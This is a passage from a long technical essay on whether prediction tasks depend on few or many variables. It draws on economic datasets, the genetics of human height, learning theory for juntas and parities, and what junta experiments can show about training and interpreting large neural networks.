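Researchers with thousands of weak candidate variables, as the Fragile Families teams had, often assume that only a few of them matter. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman called this the "bet on sparsity" in 2001. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (Athey and Imbens, 2019) quotes a later version of the argument for it. A method that assumes few variables matter can find them if the assumption is true. The assumption does little harm if it is false, because no method will do well when many variables matter.

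The Lasso is the standard method of this kind. It fits a weighted sum of the variables by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The main alternative, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which makes the weights smaller but keeps every variable in the formula.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Contribution to the discussion of “Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis”*, likens the bet on sparsity to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have much to gain if they are right and little to lose if they are wrong. Pascal's argument gives a reason to believe without being evidence that God exists. Similarly, the bet on sparsity would be equally good advice if every real task depended on thousands of variables, so it isn't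 evidence of how many tasks do.

Gelman also doubts that failure in the dense case matters much. He thinks no effect in social science is exactly zero, so there is no short list of true variables, and a researcher loses nothing by failing to find one. The researcher may still want good predictions, and some methods could predict better than others even if none does well. Researchers can test whether sparse or dense methods predict better.

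### Six economic datasets

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) ran such a test in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*. Their model is a weighted sum in which each candidate predictor has a probability q of getting a non-zero weight. The non-zero weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and both q and the curve's width are unknown. A model can avoid overfitting either by using few predictors or by keeping all the weights small. For example, five predictors with typical weights of 0.45 (in units of the noise's standard deviation) could explain half the variation in an outcome, and so could 100 predictors with typical weights of 0.1.

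Giannone and colleagues started by treating all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior, which is how probable each value is given the data.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most probable q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 0.23 |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | 1 |
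| Yearly US stock returns above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 1, but all values nearly as probable |
| Monthly stock returns of US firms | 144 | 1.4 million | Between 0 and 1 |
| Change in murder rates of US states | 284 | 576 | Close to 0 |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | 1 |

Only the murder-rate data gave a clearly sparse result. One predictor, the square of income, entered 65% of the models, another entered about 10%, and the rest entered far fewer. All of the models also included the abortion rate and 12 indicators for the year, so even these models were larger than those figures suggest.

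Giannone and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. It usually recovered the right share of predictors. When the predictors explained only 5% of the variation, it tended to find too few. That error can't explain the dense results, but it might have contributed to the sparse one. The Lasso did worse, setting most of the weights to zero even when all 100 predictors mattered, so a Lasso formula with few variables is not evidence that only a few matter.

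The value of 0.23 for industrial production corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors. There are more than 10²⁹ possible sets of 30, and the posterior was spread over so many of them that no predictor was consistently left out.

Near-duplicate predictors can produce this pattern. Suppose 20 predictors form ten pairs of near-duplicates, and a good prediction needs one from each pair. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different models with ten predictors fit about equally well. Each model has a probability of about 0.1%, and each predictor appears in half of the models, so the data determine how many predictors are needed but not which ones.

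Giannone and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out data. For countries' economic growth, for example, they fitted the models to a random half of the countries, predicted growth in the other half, and repeated this 100 times. An average over models of all sizes generally predicted better than an average over models with at most five or ten predictors, except on the murder-rate data. The single best small model usually predicted even worse. Assuming sparsity can therefore make predictions worse, even with as few as 90 observations.

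### The dispute over the prior

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier draft by arguing that the method itself produces dense results. They reanalysed five of the six datasets after adding two columns of random numbers to each. In the murder-rate data, the random columns entered only 2% and 4% of the models. But they entered 56% and 55% of the models for the growth of countries, and 71% and 48% of those for yearly stock returns. A real predictor that enters half the models for these two outcomes may therefore be useless too.

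Fava and Lopes explain that giving a predictor a tiny weight has almost the same effect as leaving it out, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the data. They then replaced the bell curve with a distribution that makes a few large weights more plausible. For the court rulings, the number of predictors that entered more than half of the models fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, only 7 of the 130 passed this threshold.

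However, a typical model can contain many more predictors than the number that appear in over 50% of models. If each of the 130 predictors entered 23% of the models, none would pass that threshold, but the average model would still contain about 30.

Fava and Lopes accept the original paper's main advice, that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence, but they argue that this prior can't show which datasets are dense. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) likewise reports that the choice of prior strongly affected how sparse its estimates were. Giannone and colleagues say they got similar results from a version that mixed two bell curves, one wide and one narrow. Their tests on held-back data answer the objection better, because comparing prediction errors doesn't require deciding whether a tiny weight is really zero.

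Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, use no priors. They compare the Lasso with ordinary least squares, which keeps every variable without a penalty. If few variables matter, the Lasso should fit the data almost as well as least squares. They examined seven outcomes from three published studies of how one factor affects another, such as the effect of abortion on crime. For six of the seven, at least one test rejected sparsity.

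Most of these rejections concern a second formula that the studies also need, which predicts the factor of interest (here, the abortion rate) from the other variables. For the formula that predicts the outcome, the test rejected sparsity in only two of the seven cases at the usual 5% level. Murder rates weren't one of the two, which agrees with the earlier result. But a weak test can fail to reject sparsity even when sparsity doesn't hold, and Kolesár and colleagues say the power of their tests is hard to analyse.

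They also show that a routine choice of columns can make the same data sparse or dense. Suppose a table records which of four regions each person lives in, and only the South differs from the rest. Three yes-or-no columns are enough, because anyone who isn't in those three regions must be in the fourth. If the table leaves out the column for the North, only the column for the South needs a non-zero weight. If it leaves out the column for the South, all three remaining columns do. Least squares gives the same predictions either way, but the Lasso may not. In the crime data, changing which redundant columns were dropped moved the Lasso-based estimates by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors.

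Research is still divided on whether asset prices depend on few or many factors. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) starts with no preference for either, finds strong support for a dense model, and reports that imposing sparsity makes its pricing worse. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds that sparse selection starts to outperform a dense method once the number of candidate features becomes very large. Both results could be right, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a few that each summarise what many of the original variables contribute.

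### Good predictions from a few of many relevant variables

A sparse formula can predict well even when the best formula is dense. Suppose ten economic indicators measure the same hidden factor, such as the general state of the economy. The factor has variance 1, and each indicator adds independent noise with variance 0.1. The outcome is the factor plus noise with variance 1, so no formula can explain more than 50% of its variation. The best formula using m of the indicators weights each by 1/(m + 0.1).

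| Indicators used | Weight on each | Variation in the outcome explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 45.5% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 49.5% |

The best formula weights all ten indicators equally, and dropping any one of them loses some accuracy. Yet a single indicator explains 92% of what all ten explain together.

Because all ten indicators are equally good, chance variation in the sample determines which one a sparse method picks. If two researchers each draw a sample and pick one indicator, they will agree only 10% of the time. If each picks three, the probability that they choose the same three is 1 in 120. Their predictions will still be very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 even if they have no indicators in common.

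*Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) proves a general version of this for the Lasso. In the paper's model, a few hidden factors produce both the outcome and a large number of measured variables. As the number of variables grows, the best formula has more non-zero weights, but the sum of their absolute values stays bounded. In the example above, the weights add up to 0.99 with ten indicators and to almost exactly 1 with a thousand. The Lasso penalises this sum rather than the number of non-zero weights, so having many small weights like these doesn't hurt its predictions.

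Bratsberg and colleagues simulated three hidden factors, 100 observations and up to 10,000 variables. As the number of variables rose, the Lasso's predictions generally improved while its estimates of the weights got worse. The guarantee weakens as the number of hidden factors grows, and they don't expect the Lasso to work well when there are very many.

They argue that measurements of gene activity often have this structure, because many genes respond to the same biological processes. They cite a 2005 analysis of breast cancer data that found several different sets of 70 genes that predicted survival equally well. A researcher who found only one of these sets might have mistaken it for the list of genes that drive the disease. Economic data can have the same structure, and *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) starts from the observation that hidden factors make the weights in an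 economic formula dense.

So a short formula's accuracy is weak evidence that the other variables are irrelevant. Testing the leftover variables on their own, as Grinsztajn and colleagues did with benchmark tables, is more informative. In the example, the nine indicators that a one-variable formula ignores would together predict slightly better than the one it uses.

### Human height

Height is the clearest case of a trait that depends on a very large number of variables. The variables are genetic variants, places in the genome where people differ, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, about 80% of the variation in height is heritable. The first three studies to search the whole genome, which together covered more than 50,000 people, found 54 relevant locations that explained about 5% of the variation.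 A later study of more than 180,000 people found 180 such locations.

Yengo and colleagues (2022) found 12,111 variants associated with height in data from 5.4 million people (*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*). According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*, these account for nearly all the heritability of height that comes from common variants in people of European ancestry. They account for much less in other populations.

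The count rose with study size because most of the effects are tiny. Even if the 12,111 variants explained the full 80%, the average variant would explain only 0.007% of the variation, a correlation of 0.008 with height. In a sample of 50,000 people, a variant with no effect typically shows a correlation of about 0.0045 by chance. Geneticists test around a million variants at once, so they accept a correlation only if it is at least about 5.5 times the chance level. Detecting the average variant would therefore take roughly 450,000 people. An analyst with only 50,000 would have found just the largest effects, and height would have appeared to depend on few variants.

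Unlike the ten indicators, most of these variants also can't replace one another. Children inherit variants on different chromosomes independently, so one carries almost no information about another. If all 12,111 had equal effects, any 100 would explain less than 1% of what the full set explains. Real effects are unequal, so the best 100 would do better, but the 5% explained by the first 54 locations shows that a short list still explains little.

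Height might still count as a junta by the ratio of k to n alone, because 12,111 is well under 1% of the millions of common variants. But the label would be of little use, because junta experiments typically use only a handful of relevant inputs, few enough to list every combination of their values. The 12,111 variants, with three possible values each, have far too many combinations to list.

A single-gene disease is much closer to the juntas that theorists study. Whether someone has the most common form of sickle-cell anaemia depends on one position in one gene, where they must have inherited the sickle version from both parents. The rest of the genome can affect how severe the disease is, but not who has it. Early in the twentieth century, geneticists who studied such traits argued with those who studied continuous ones like height. As *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*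 recounts, R. A. Fisher reconciled the two sides in 1918 by showing that many genes with separate effects can add up to continuous variation.

### Many variables but few interactions

Geneticists predict height with a sum much like Fisher's:

predicted height = average height + Σ (effect of variant i) × (copies of variant i)

This formula has thousands of relevant variables but degree 1, since no term multiplies two variants together. Sickle-cell anaemia, by contrast, depends on a single position, and its effect isn't additive, because one copy of the variant doesn't cause the disease but two copies do.

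The success of the sum is weaker evidence against interactions than it seems. The usual estimate of heritability from common variants measures only additive effects, so a list of variants could account for the whole estimate even if interactions existed. Interactions can also look additive when one version of a gene is much more common. Suppose a trait appears only if two genes both work, and each works in 90% of people. The rule is an AND, but a sum of the two genes explains 95% of the variation in the trait. If each gene worked in 50% of people, the sum would explain only 67%. So the low degree describes how people differ, and the underlying biology may still involve many interactions.

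It also applies only to height as a number. Whether someone is taller than 180 cm depends on whether the same sum passes a cut-off, and a cut-off creates high-order terms, as it does in the majority function.

### The search for better variables

A dense task can become sparse with better variables. If the hidden factor behind the ten indicators could be observed, it would be the only variable needed. Economists often estimate such factors by combining many indicators, with partial success. Beyhum and Striaukas (2023), in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models*, tested whether a few estimated factors are enough to predict each of about 120 monthly US economic series, or whether some individual indicators add information. At the 5% level, they rejected the factors-only model for roughly half of the series, including 7 of the 9 for consumption, orders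 and inventories but none of the 10 for housing. Many of these series may therefore be better described by a few factors and a few individual indicators together than by either alone. Because the factors are still weighted sums of all the indicators, such a model is closer to a multi-index function than to a junta on the original columns.

A summary counts as a better variable only if researchers can construct it without using the outcome. The predicted height in the formula above does not qualify, because researchers can calculate that single number only after estimating thousands of effects from people whose height they know. Giannone and colleagues likewise consider only variables chosen without using the outcome.

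For genetic traits, the best-known candidates are core genes. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, observed that the variants linked to a typical disease lie across most of the genome, many near genes with no obvious connection to it. To explain this, they proposed an "omnigenic" model in which a few core genes affect a trait directly and many peripheral genes affect it indirectly, by changing how active the core genes are. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

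If ten core genes each respond to 1,000 different peripheral genes, the trait depends on more than 10,000 genes. But if researchers can measure the activity of the core genes in the right tissue at the right stage of life, the trait depends on only ten variables, so the task would be sparse when the inputs are gene activity, even though it is dense when they are DNA.

Some geneticists agree that gene regulation is important but doubt that dividing genes into core and peripheral ones is useful, because the division assumes that only a few genes have key roles in a disease. Boyle and colleagues defended the model in *Omnigenic Model* (2017), arguing that geneticists can no longer expect every variant that affects disease risk to do so simply and directly.

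Studies of simpler traits give each side some support. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* examined traits such as blood urate levels, for which biologists already know much of the chemistry. The strongest signals pointed to core genes and pathways, as the omnigenic model predicts. Yet even urate was highly polygenic, meaning that very many variants affect it. For a typical trait, the strongest variants explain only a small part of the heritability, and tens of thousands of others account for most of it. Knowing the pathway helps explain how the trait works but doesn't give a short list of variants that predicts it.

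Body measurements can be better variables than genetic variants. The same paper gives the example of diabetes, which depends on blood lipids, body fat and how well insulin-producing cells work. The risk might be a fairly simple function of a few such quantities, even if thousands of variants affect each one.

Two columns, the mother's height and the father's, explain much of the variation in people's height. If height is 80% heritable, the genetic effects are additive, and parents choose each other without regard to height, then the average of the parents' heights explains 0.8² × ½ = 32% of the variation in their children's, over six times what the first 54 locations in the genome explained. The parents' heights reflect the combined effect of thousands of variants, but they don't show which variants those are.

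## What carries over from junta experiments to large models

Most of the evidence so far counts against treating language, images or economic data as juntas. But theorists know far more about how networks learn juntas than about how they learn from photographs or text. Only some of that knowledge applies beyond the specific setup of the junta experiments.

### The cost of learning a junta

A set of random examples can contain enough information to identify a junta even when finding it would take too much computation. According to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026), about 2^k · log n labelled examples are enough for a function that depends on k of n bits. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about 10,000 examples, apart from constants. The obvious method is to check every set of ten bits to see whether those bits determine the label.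 This takes time of about n^k, and there are 2.6 × 10²³ such sets.

*Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) gave the first large speedup. It proved that every junta is simple in at least one of two ways. Its label may correlate with the parity of some set of at most about 0.7k relevant bits, which a program can find by testing all sets up to that size. Otherwise, the function is a polynomial of degree at most about 0.3k in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), which a program can find by solving linear equations. Either way, the time is roughly n^(0.7k). Gregory Valiant later lowered the exponent to about 0.6k, which *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) still lists as the record. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^k is 10³⁰, and the two algorithms reduce this to about 10²¹ and 10¹⁸.

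This algorithm can easily learn a parity of ten bits. A parity is a sum modulo 2, so a little over 1,000 examples give enough equations to work out which bits are in it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, instead relies on averages over examples, such as the average product of the label and some quantity computed from the input. When the label is a parity, it has zero correlation with the parity of any other set of bits, so these averages can't distinguish a guess with nine of the ten bits right from one with none.

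According to Mossel and colleagues, if a method learns only from q such averages, each accurate to within τ, then q/τ² must be at least the number of possible sets of k bits.

Parities are not typical juntas, though, and experiments with them measure something close to the worst case for gradient descent. If a coin flip sets the output for each combination of the k relevant bits, the probability that a given relevant bit has no correlation with the label is 2.5% when k = 10 and 0.08% when k = 20. A program can therefore find the relevant bits of most random juntas by testing one bit at a time. This also works for AND, majority and every other function in which turning a bit on never turns the output off.

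### Staircases and leap complexity

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) proposed a measure called leap complexity to explain why some juntas are much easier for networks to learn than others. For any ordering of the terms in a function's Fourier expansion, each term adds some number of variables that did not appear in earlier terms. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the ordering that makes the largest number as small as possible.

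The function x1x2x3 has a single term that introduces three variables at once, so its leap is 3. In the staircase x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, each term adds one variable, so the leap is 1. Both functions are juntas on the same three variables and have degree 3.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on one new example per step needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function with leap L, except that it needs about n steps when L is 1. The table compares this with kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features chosen before training. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

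| Function | New variables per term | Leap | Training steps (conjectured) | Examples for kernel methods (proved minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | n | n³ |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 1, 2 | 2 | n | n³ |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 3 | n² | n³ |
| x1x2 + x1x2x3x4 | 2, 2 | 2 | n | n⁴ |
| x1x2x3x4 | 4 | 4 | n³ | n⁴ |

With 1,000 inputs, the staircase would take on the order of 1,000 steps and x1x2x3 on the order of a million. The last two rows show that an extra term can make a function easier to learn. Adding x1x2 to x1x2x3x4 reduces the steps from about n³ to about n.

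This happens because a network starts training with small random weights, each about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of inputs. For a term with k variables, the gradient on a relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, or about n^(−(k−1)/2). With 1,000 inputs, this is about 1 for a single variable, 0.001 for three variables and 0.00003 for four. In the staircase, the first term quickly produces a large weight on x1. That weight makes the gradient from x1x2 on the weight for x2 large too, and the weight for x3 then grows in the same way.

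When a function has larger leaps, the error stays almost flat while the network learns the next group of variables, then drops suddenly. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on x1 + x1⋯x5 + x1⋯x9 + x1⋯x14 with 100 inputs. The terms add one, four, four and five new variables, and the network learned them in that order, with long plateaus between them.

A function with low leap can still depend on many variables. Majority and the address function on 11 bits both have leap 1 and depend on all 11 bits. But the conjecture assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as n grows, and it can fail otherwise. For example, a function with a separate term for each of 1,000 relevant variables, plus a parity of 500 of them, has leap 1. A network could find the relevant variables quickly but might never fit the parity.

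Only part of this theory is proven. Abbe and colleagues prove the minimum for kernel methods and show that, on bits, any method using noisy averages of the label times some function of the input needs at least about n^L such averages. The second result doesn't strictly apply to training on one example at a time. Their proof that networks succeed applies to independent Gaussian inputs, networks with one hidden layer, and functions in which each term contains the previous one. It also requires a modified training procedure that trains the layers separately and limits the size of the weights. For ordinary training on bits, the evidence is experiments and an earlier theorem about leap 1, which has exceptions for certain exact combinations of Fourier weights.

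### When inputs depend on one another

The theory of leaps assumes independent inputs, but the inputs in text, photographs and most tables are not independent. Without that assumption, the hardness of parities largely disappears. Mossel and colleagues show that even when the bits remain independent, biasing them slightly makes juntas with few relevant variables easy to learn, for almost every choice of biases. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* calls the hardness "extremely brittle".

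Suppose the label is x1x2x3, and x3 equals x2 in 75% of examples. The product x2x3 then averages 0.5, so the label has a correlation of 0.5 with x1. About 100 examples are enough to pick out x1 from 1,000 inputs, because chance correlations in a sample of that size are typically about 0.1. A program can then find the other two variables by searching about 500,000 pairs instead of 166 million triples.

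Dependence between variables can make a task easier to learn, but it can also make the relevant variables harder to identify, because irrelevant ones may correlate with the label. If an irrelevant bit x4 equals x1 in 80% of examples, it has a correlation of 0.3 with the label. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* compares only examples that agree on every variable directly linked to x4. Among those examples, x4 has no correlation with the label. The paper proves that this method learns juntas on up to about log n variables in polynomial time, provided that each variable has few direct links and its bias has been shifted by a small random amount.

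Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, studied how dependence changes the training curve. They noticed that a network whose training had long plateaus on an artificial task improved smoothly on CIFAR-10. In the artificial task, the network must distinguish pure noise from noise that contains two hidden signals. Each signal is a fixed direction in the input space multiplied by a random number that varies between examples. The first signal affects the correlations between pairs of inputs. The second appears only in the joint behaviour of four or more inputs, unless the two random numbers are correlated.

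When the random numbers are independent, a single neuron needs about n · log² n examples to detect the first direction and about n³ to detect the second. When they are correlated, n · log² n examples are enough for both. For n = 128 inputs, ignoring constants, detecting the second direction then takes about 3,000 examples instead of 2 million. In simulations with 512 hidden neurons, correlation let the network start using the second signal after about 10,000 steps instead of about a million, and the plateaus disappeared.

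The proof covers only how one neuron first detects the signals, and only for the half of random starts in which two signs match. The similarity to CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence about photographs, because Bardone and Goldt introduced the correlation to reproduce that smooth curve. Other things could also smooth the curve, such as the network learning many tasks at different times.

### Many tasks, each with its own variables

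A junta experiment has one target and one set of relevant inputs, whereas a language model learns thousands of skills at once, and the words that matter differ from prompt to prompt. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced multitask sparse parity, an artificial task with both properties of language models. Each input has a row of control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by a row of data bits. The active control bit indicates the task, and each task has its own small set of data bits whose parity is the label. Some tasks are much more common than others.

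With 500 tasks that each use three of 100 data bits, almost every data bit is relevant to some task, but only three matter in any one example. The function therefore has per-input sparsity, like the address function.

Michaud and colleagues found that networks learn each task suddenly, generally the common ones first, while the total error falls smoothly. To see how this can happen, suppose the i-th most common task has frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), and a network learns a task after seeing a fixed number of examples of it. Ten times as much data then lets the network learn about five times as many tasks, because 10^(1/1.4) = 5.2. The share of examples that come from unlearned tasks falls by about half, because 5.2^(−0.4) = 0.52. Each further tenfold increase has the same effect, so the total error follows a power law.

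A model trained on many tasks can therefore learn individual tasks suddenly even when its overall loss curve is smooth. But a smooth curve isn't evidence of sudden learning, since learning every task gradually would also produce one. Michaud and colleagues compared language models of increasing size and found that the loss fell abruptly on some individual tokens and gradually on others.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) added tasks that combine simpler ones. Networks learned the combined tasks much faster when the training data also included the simpler tasks. This is like a staircase whose steps belong to different tasks. A parity that takes a great deal of training to learn alone might be learned quickly as part of varied training data, so experiments on isolated parities probably overstate how much training a large model would need.

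Multitask sparse parity is still much simpler than real text. The control bits identify the task exactly, and each task on its own is a junta. Experiments on it therefore provide no information about how networks learn tasks such as judging a long review, where dozens of words each add a little evidence.

### Larger networks and repeated data

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, but the limit on learning from averages applies at any size. Suppose a network with a trillion weights trains for a million steps, and each step supplies one average per weight, accurate to within 0.001. Then q/τ², the number of averages divided by the square of their error, is 10²⁴. This is just above the minimum for a parity of ten bits out of 1,000, but far below the 3.4 × 10⁴¹ needed for 20 bits. A larger network wouldn't learn the 20-bit parity from noisy averages unless the data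 contained some other clue.

Depth could change the number of examples a model needs more than size does. In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026), Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues studied targets with two stages. The first computes several hidden features, each a quadratic function of the n inputs, and the second computes a quadratic function of those features. The target therefore has degree 4, so kernel methods need about n⁴ examples. A method that recovers the hidden features first should need only about n² times the number of features. With 100 inputs and ten features, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

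Simulations fit this prediction, but one step of the argument is still a conjecture, and the method uses a separate statistical procedure for each layer instead of ordinary training. If ordinarily trained networks do something similar, estimates of the number of training examples needed that are based on shallow networks could be far too high for deep ones.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for a function of n inputs with leap L of 2 or more, reusing examples lowers the number needed from about n^(L−1) to about n^(L/2). For x1x2x3, which has leap 3, with 1,000 inputs, that is about 32,000 instead of a million. The higher count assumes fresh examples, which is closer to the truth for pretraining a language model, where developers pass over most of the text once or a few times, than for fine-tuning on a small dataset.

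In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) say that the theory behind plateaus and jumps applies most directly to early training and simple settings. In larger networks, the same effects mix with noisy changes across many weights, which may also make plateaus and jumps less distinct. The paper cites a study that found roughly the pattern the theory predicts early in the training of text transformers, so the theory isn't limited to toy tasks, but it may describe only one phase of training.

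### Whether training finds a hidden composition

Leap theory is about finding relevant variables. The hierarchical-locality hypothesis can explain learning only if ordinary training can find the small functions inside a composition, and leap theory doesn't settle whether it can. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, built a benchmark called CSFRBench to test whether it can. Each artificial target is a network of small functions, but the learner sees only the inputs and a noisy version of the final output.

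The main settings have eight inputs, all relevant, and a local arity of 2. Each small function is the sum of a smooth function of its first input, a smooth function of its second, and a product of such functions. Because of the first two terms, intermediate results usually have some correlation with the final output, as they do in a staircase but not in a parity.

Zhou and colleagues know the true structure, so they can build a reference network with only the connections the target requires. An ordinary dense network has those connections and many others, so it can compute everything the reference network can. It still needed much more data to reach the same accuracy, and the difference must therefore come from training.

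They also tested a new method, Learned Wiring or LeWi, which gives every neuron a position in a three-dimensional space. Neurons in neighbouring layers connect only if they are within a fixed distance of each other, and training adjusts the positions along with the weights. Moving one neuron can change many connections at once. The table compares the methods by the area under the curve of error against the number of training examples, on a logarithmic scale. A smaller area means a method learns from less data.

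| Target | LeWi's area compared with the dense network's |
|---|---|
| Tree with four levels | 20% smaller |
| Tree with five levels (16 inputs) | 32% smaller |
| Graph that reuses intermediate results | 34% smaller |
| Separate modules | 56% smaller |
| 32 randomly drawn graphs | 27% smaller |
| One function that takes many inputs at once | Larger |

On the four-level tree, LeWi closed 51% of the gap between the dense network and the reference network. Training can therefore recover part of the benefit of a hidden composition when the structure isn't specified in advance, but it missed about half here, even with only eight inputs.

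The last row is a control, and it shows that LeWi isn't better than the dense network on every target. Zhou and colleagues then added 24 inputs that had no effect, which turned the target into a junta on 8 of 32 inputs. With these inputs added, LeWi outperformed the dense network on the control too, and its advantage grew in all seven settings they tried. LeWi can therefore do better by ignoring irrelevant inputs, even when the target has no compositional structure.

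This makes the results on less artificial tasks hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues tested LeWi on 17 world-model tasks, in which a network predicts how the state of a simulated environment, such as a robot arm, changes after an action. LeWi beat the dense network on 16 of them and won 99 of 119 comparisons with seven other methods in total. Composition could explain LeWi's advantage, but so could state variables that don't matter for the prediction.

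The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. The researchers started with 21 tasks and kept those that a fairly small network could learn and where more data would still help. Simulators also follow equations that programmers wrote, often with only a few quantities in each, so success on them isn't evidence about photographs or text.

The pattern of results across tasks is more informative than the number of wins. LeWi's gains were largest and most consistent in control and navigation tasks with few state variables. Most of its ties and losses came from robots with many linked joints and from tasks that involve handling objects. This fits the idea that LeWi benefits from small functions of few variables, but tasks with few state variables are also simpler in other ways. A direct test would extract the true dependencies from each simulator's code and compare them with the connections that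 LeWi learned. When Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for their artificial targets, the learned connections matched the true ones more than three times as well as random ones did.

### Testing interpretability tools

The n^k running time of learning a junta doesn't apply to interpretability tools, because they can choose inputs and run the model on them. Mossel and colleagues describe a fast method that they credit to Blum and Langley. If two inputs give different outputs, turning one into the other by flipping one bit at a time must change the output at some point, and the bit flipped at that point is relevant. With 1,000 bits, a program can find such a bit in about ten runs of the model by binary search. It can then fix that bit and search for the next one.

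A tool that can't find the three relevant bits in a network that has learned a junta is therefore failing at an easy problem. The failure needs an explanation, but the tool may still be useful. The network may have learned to rely on some of the supposedly irrelevant bits, which the experimenter can check by flipping them. Or the tool may measure something other than whether a bit is relevant. For example, a method that gives each input a single weight will correctly give all three bits of a parity a weight of zero, because none of them has any effect on average. The same method might work well on film reviews, where single words account for most of the model's output.

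A tool can pass every junta test and still fail when the relevant variables change from one input to the next. For example, an address function might use ten address bits to select which of 1,024 data bits to output. Each address bit then has an influence of ½, and each data bit only 1/1,024. A tool that ranks variables by average importance would list the ten address bits and miss the data bit that contains the answer.

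When inputs overlap, an explanation tool may have no single correct answer to find. If two columns are copies of each other, a scoring system that accepts only one will mark a good explanation wrong if it names the other. When thousands of inputs matter, as they do for height, a tool that returns the 20 most important could be right about all 20 and still explain very little.

Experimenters can test for each of these problems while still knowing the true function, which is the main advantage of juntas. In multitask sparse parity, the relevant inputs vary with the task. Adding noisy copies of some bits creates inputs with overlapping information, and a weighted vote of several thousand bits has too many relevant inputs for a short list.

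CSFRBench also illustrates the difference between information that a network contains and information that it uses. In dense networks trained on the four-level tree, a linear formula could recover the first intermediate results from the first hidden layer with an R² of about 0.8. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the activity that seemed to represent such a result with activity from another input. The resulting changes in output matched the true function's predictions with an R² of only 0.33 to 0.41. Some of this shortfall comes from the test itself, because even the reference networks scored only 0.55 to 0.63. But a tool that only checks whether a value can be recovered would overestimate how much these networks rely on it, and could make the same mistake with a model of any size.

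Numerical predictions are much harder to transfer. To use leap complexity to predict how much data a language model needs for some skill, researchers would have to identify the internal variables the model uses, show that the skill depends on a few of them, and know the terms of the function that relates them to the skill. They would also have to check that dependence between the variables doesn't provide a shortcut.

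A test score can jump suddenly even when a model improves gradually, so a jump does not show that the model has learned something like a parity. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a problem right. If its accuracy on each step rises gradually from 90% to 99%, its score rises from 12% to 82%.

There are still good reasons for optimism about junta experiments. Dependent inputs, simpler tasks in the same training data and deeper networks can all make learning easier than it is for an isolated parity, so the worst-case difficulty needn't apply to large models. Toy models have also led to practical tools. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Researchers first used a toy model to test the underlying hypothesis about how networks store features, then developed the method for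 language models. Greenspan and colleagues propose a similar programme using artificial data with a known hierarchy.

They also caution that toy models lose their value if the findings don't transfer. Like Danhofer and colleagues, they note that efficient representation doesn't guarantee efficient learning. The dense networks in CSFRBench show this gap on a very small scale. Even if researchers proved that a real task was a composition of small functions, a trained model might compute it in some other way. An interpretability tool therefore has to find the structure in the model itself, which may not match the structure of the task.
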